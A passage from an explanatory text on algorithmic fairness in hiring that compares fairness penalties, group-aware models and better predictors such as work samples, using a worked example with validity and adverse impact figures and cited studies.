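Without a penalty, the hobby recovers only a small part of what group membership would add. With the penalty, the blind model comes close to the group-aware model's adverse impact ratio, but the employer hires different people. Members of B without the hobby need 0.95 on the test, more than under any other model, and only 7% of them get a job, compared with 10% when the employer used the test alone. Members of A with the hobby need 0.38. The average performance of those hired is the lowest in the table, but only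 about 0.01 standard deviations lower than with the test alone.

If the employer had only the test score, and the two groups performed equally well at the same score, the bonus would change nobody's result until λ reached nearly five standard deviations of performance. Beyond that, the model would start to accept people with extremely low scores, because they are the most likely to belong to B.

The example also shows an exception to the claim that a penalty must create predictive bias. The two groups' average performance differs by 0.05. The blind model with the hobby but no penalty predicts a difference of 0.19 because it underpredicts B's performance. Adding the penalty reduces the predicted difference to 0.03. A penalty can therefore reduce the average error when the ordinary model underpredicts the minority's performance, while making the ranking within each group worse. The same penalty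 increases the error when the ordinary model is unbiased or overpredicts the minority's performance, as in the video interviews.

An employer can't use the penalty to tell these cases apart, because the penalty depends on the gap in scores, not on whether the gap is accurate. A group-aware model would raise B's scores in the first case and lower them in the second.

### Better predictors

If the employer can measure what makes the groups' outcomes differ at the same test score and include it as a predictor, the model can predict accurately for both groups without using group membership. Adding group membership would not improve the predictions further.

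Suppose that B's advantage of 0.2 in the worked example comes from persistence, which the test doesn't measure. The employer adds a work sample that captures persistence, predicts performance as well as the test does and is unrelated to the test within each group. Members of B average 0.4 standard deviations higher on the work sample. Validity then rises from 0.49 to 0.71 and the adverse impact ratio from 0.46 to 0.90, compared with 0.50 and 0.87 for the group-aware model. That model used group membership as a crude substitute for persistence and raised the score of every member of B by the same amount, while the work sample identifies the persistent people in both groups.

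A better predictor doesn't always reduce adverse impact. If the blind model overpredicts B because B's members average 0.4 lower on the missing measure, adding the work sample lowers the ratio from 0.46 to 0.37. That is still well above the group-aware model's 0.22 in the same case, because members of B who do well on the work sample are no longer marked down for their group's average.

An employer can look for such a predictor by adding each candidate predictor to the model and repeating the Cleary test. If the group coefficients shrink towards zero, the new predictor accounts for the difference. In Mbekeani and Koretz's study of New York students, the students' high schools accounted for it. A college that included high school in its model would not need race to correct its predictions, but it would then lower its predictions for capable students from weaker schools.

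Zhang and colleagues recommend attending to predictors in this way rather than relying on a penalty. Personnel psychologists traditionally check each predictor for bias before using it, whereas machine-learning researchers tend to include every available predictor and leave the selection to the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues point out that a linear model built from unbiased predictors stays unbiased, while a penalized nonlinear model may not. They also find that penalties do more damage when the groups differ more on the predictors, so choosing measures with smaller gaps would help even an employer that later adds a penalty.

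The search can fail, as it did when Coots and colleagues added variables such as income to their race-blind diabetes model. Collecting an extra predictor also costs money, and the employer needs later performance records for enough people in each group to tell whether it works. Biased ratings can also mislead the search, because a predictor that explains the supervisors' prejudice would shrink the group coefficient too.
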